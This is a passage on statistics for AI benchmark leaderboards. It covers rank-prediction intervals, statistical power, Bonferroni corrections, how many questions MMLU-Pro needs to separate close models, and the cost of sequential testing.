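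The second paper also gives a method for predicting a model's rank on a new task. The method computes an interval for the model's rank on each existing task, then forms the predicted interval from a low percentile of the lower limits and a high percentile of the upper limits. Its coverage guarantee requires the new task to come from the same population as the existing ones. The guarantee can also be weak, depending on the settings. In an example with 44 models on 51 tabular datasets, the settings guarantee only 45% coverage.

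### How many instances a leaderboard needs

Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the number of instances needed for a given power. With Bonferroni over 91 pairs, 80% power requires a true difference of 3.46 + 0.84 = 4.30 standard errors, instead of 2.80 for a single test, which multiplies the required number of instances by about 2.35. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 1,770 instances for one planned comparison and 4,150 for 91. Halving the gap to 0.01 would quadruple either number, so the size of the gap usually matters more than the correction.

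Kotawala applied this calculation to 40 comparisons among five models on four benchmarks. Eleven of the observed gaps were too small to detect with 80% power on the benchmark used. These included all seven gaps of up to two percentage points and none of those above five. A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests multiplies the required number of instances by 2.11 and raises the number of such gaps from 11 to 14.

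MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,032 questions, too few to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten. A Bonferroni correction for the nine comparisons left that count at four, but allowing for similar results within each of the 14 subjects raised it to six. With that allowance, the number of questions needed to detect one 6.6-point gap rose from 432 to 13,621, because the gap came mostly from a few subjects.

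Public leaderboards have an additional problem if their operators test repeatedly as new results arrive and stop when a difference becomes significant. Kotawala calculates that using a threshold valid at every stopping point multiplies the required sample size by about 2.15 on MMLU-Pro.

These calculations are most useful before the evaluation, using a gap the evaluator has decided is worth detecting. A required sample size calculated from the observed gap only restates the p-value, and it is very imprecise when the models are close. If the observed gap is 0.005 and the true gap is 0.01, the estimate is four times too high.
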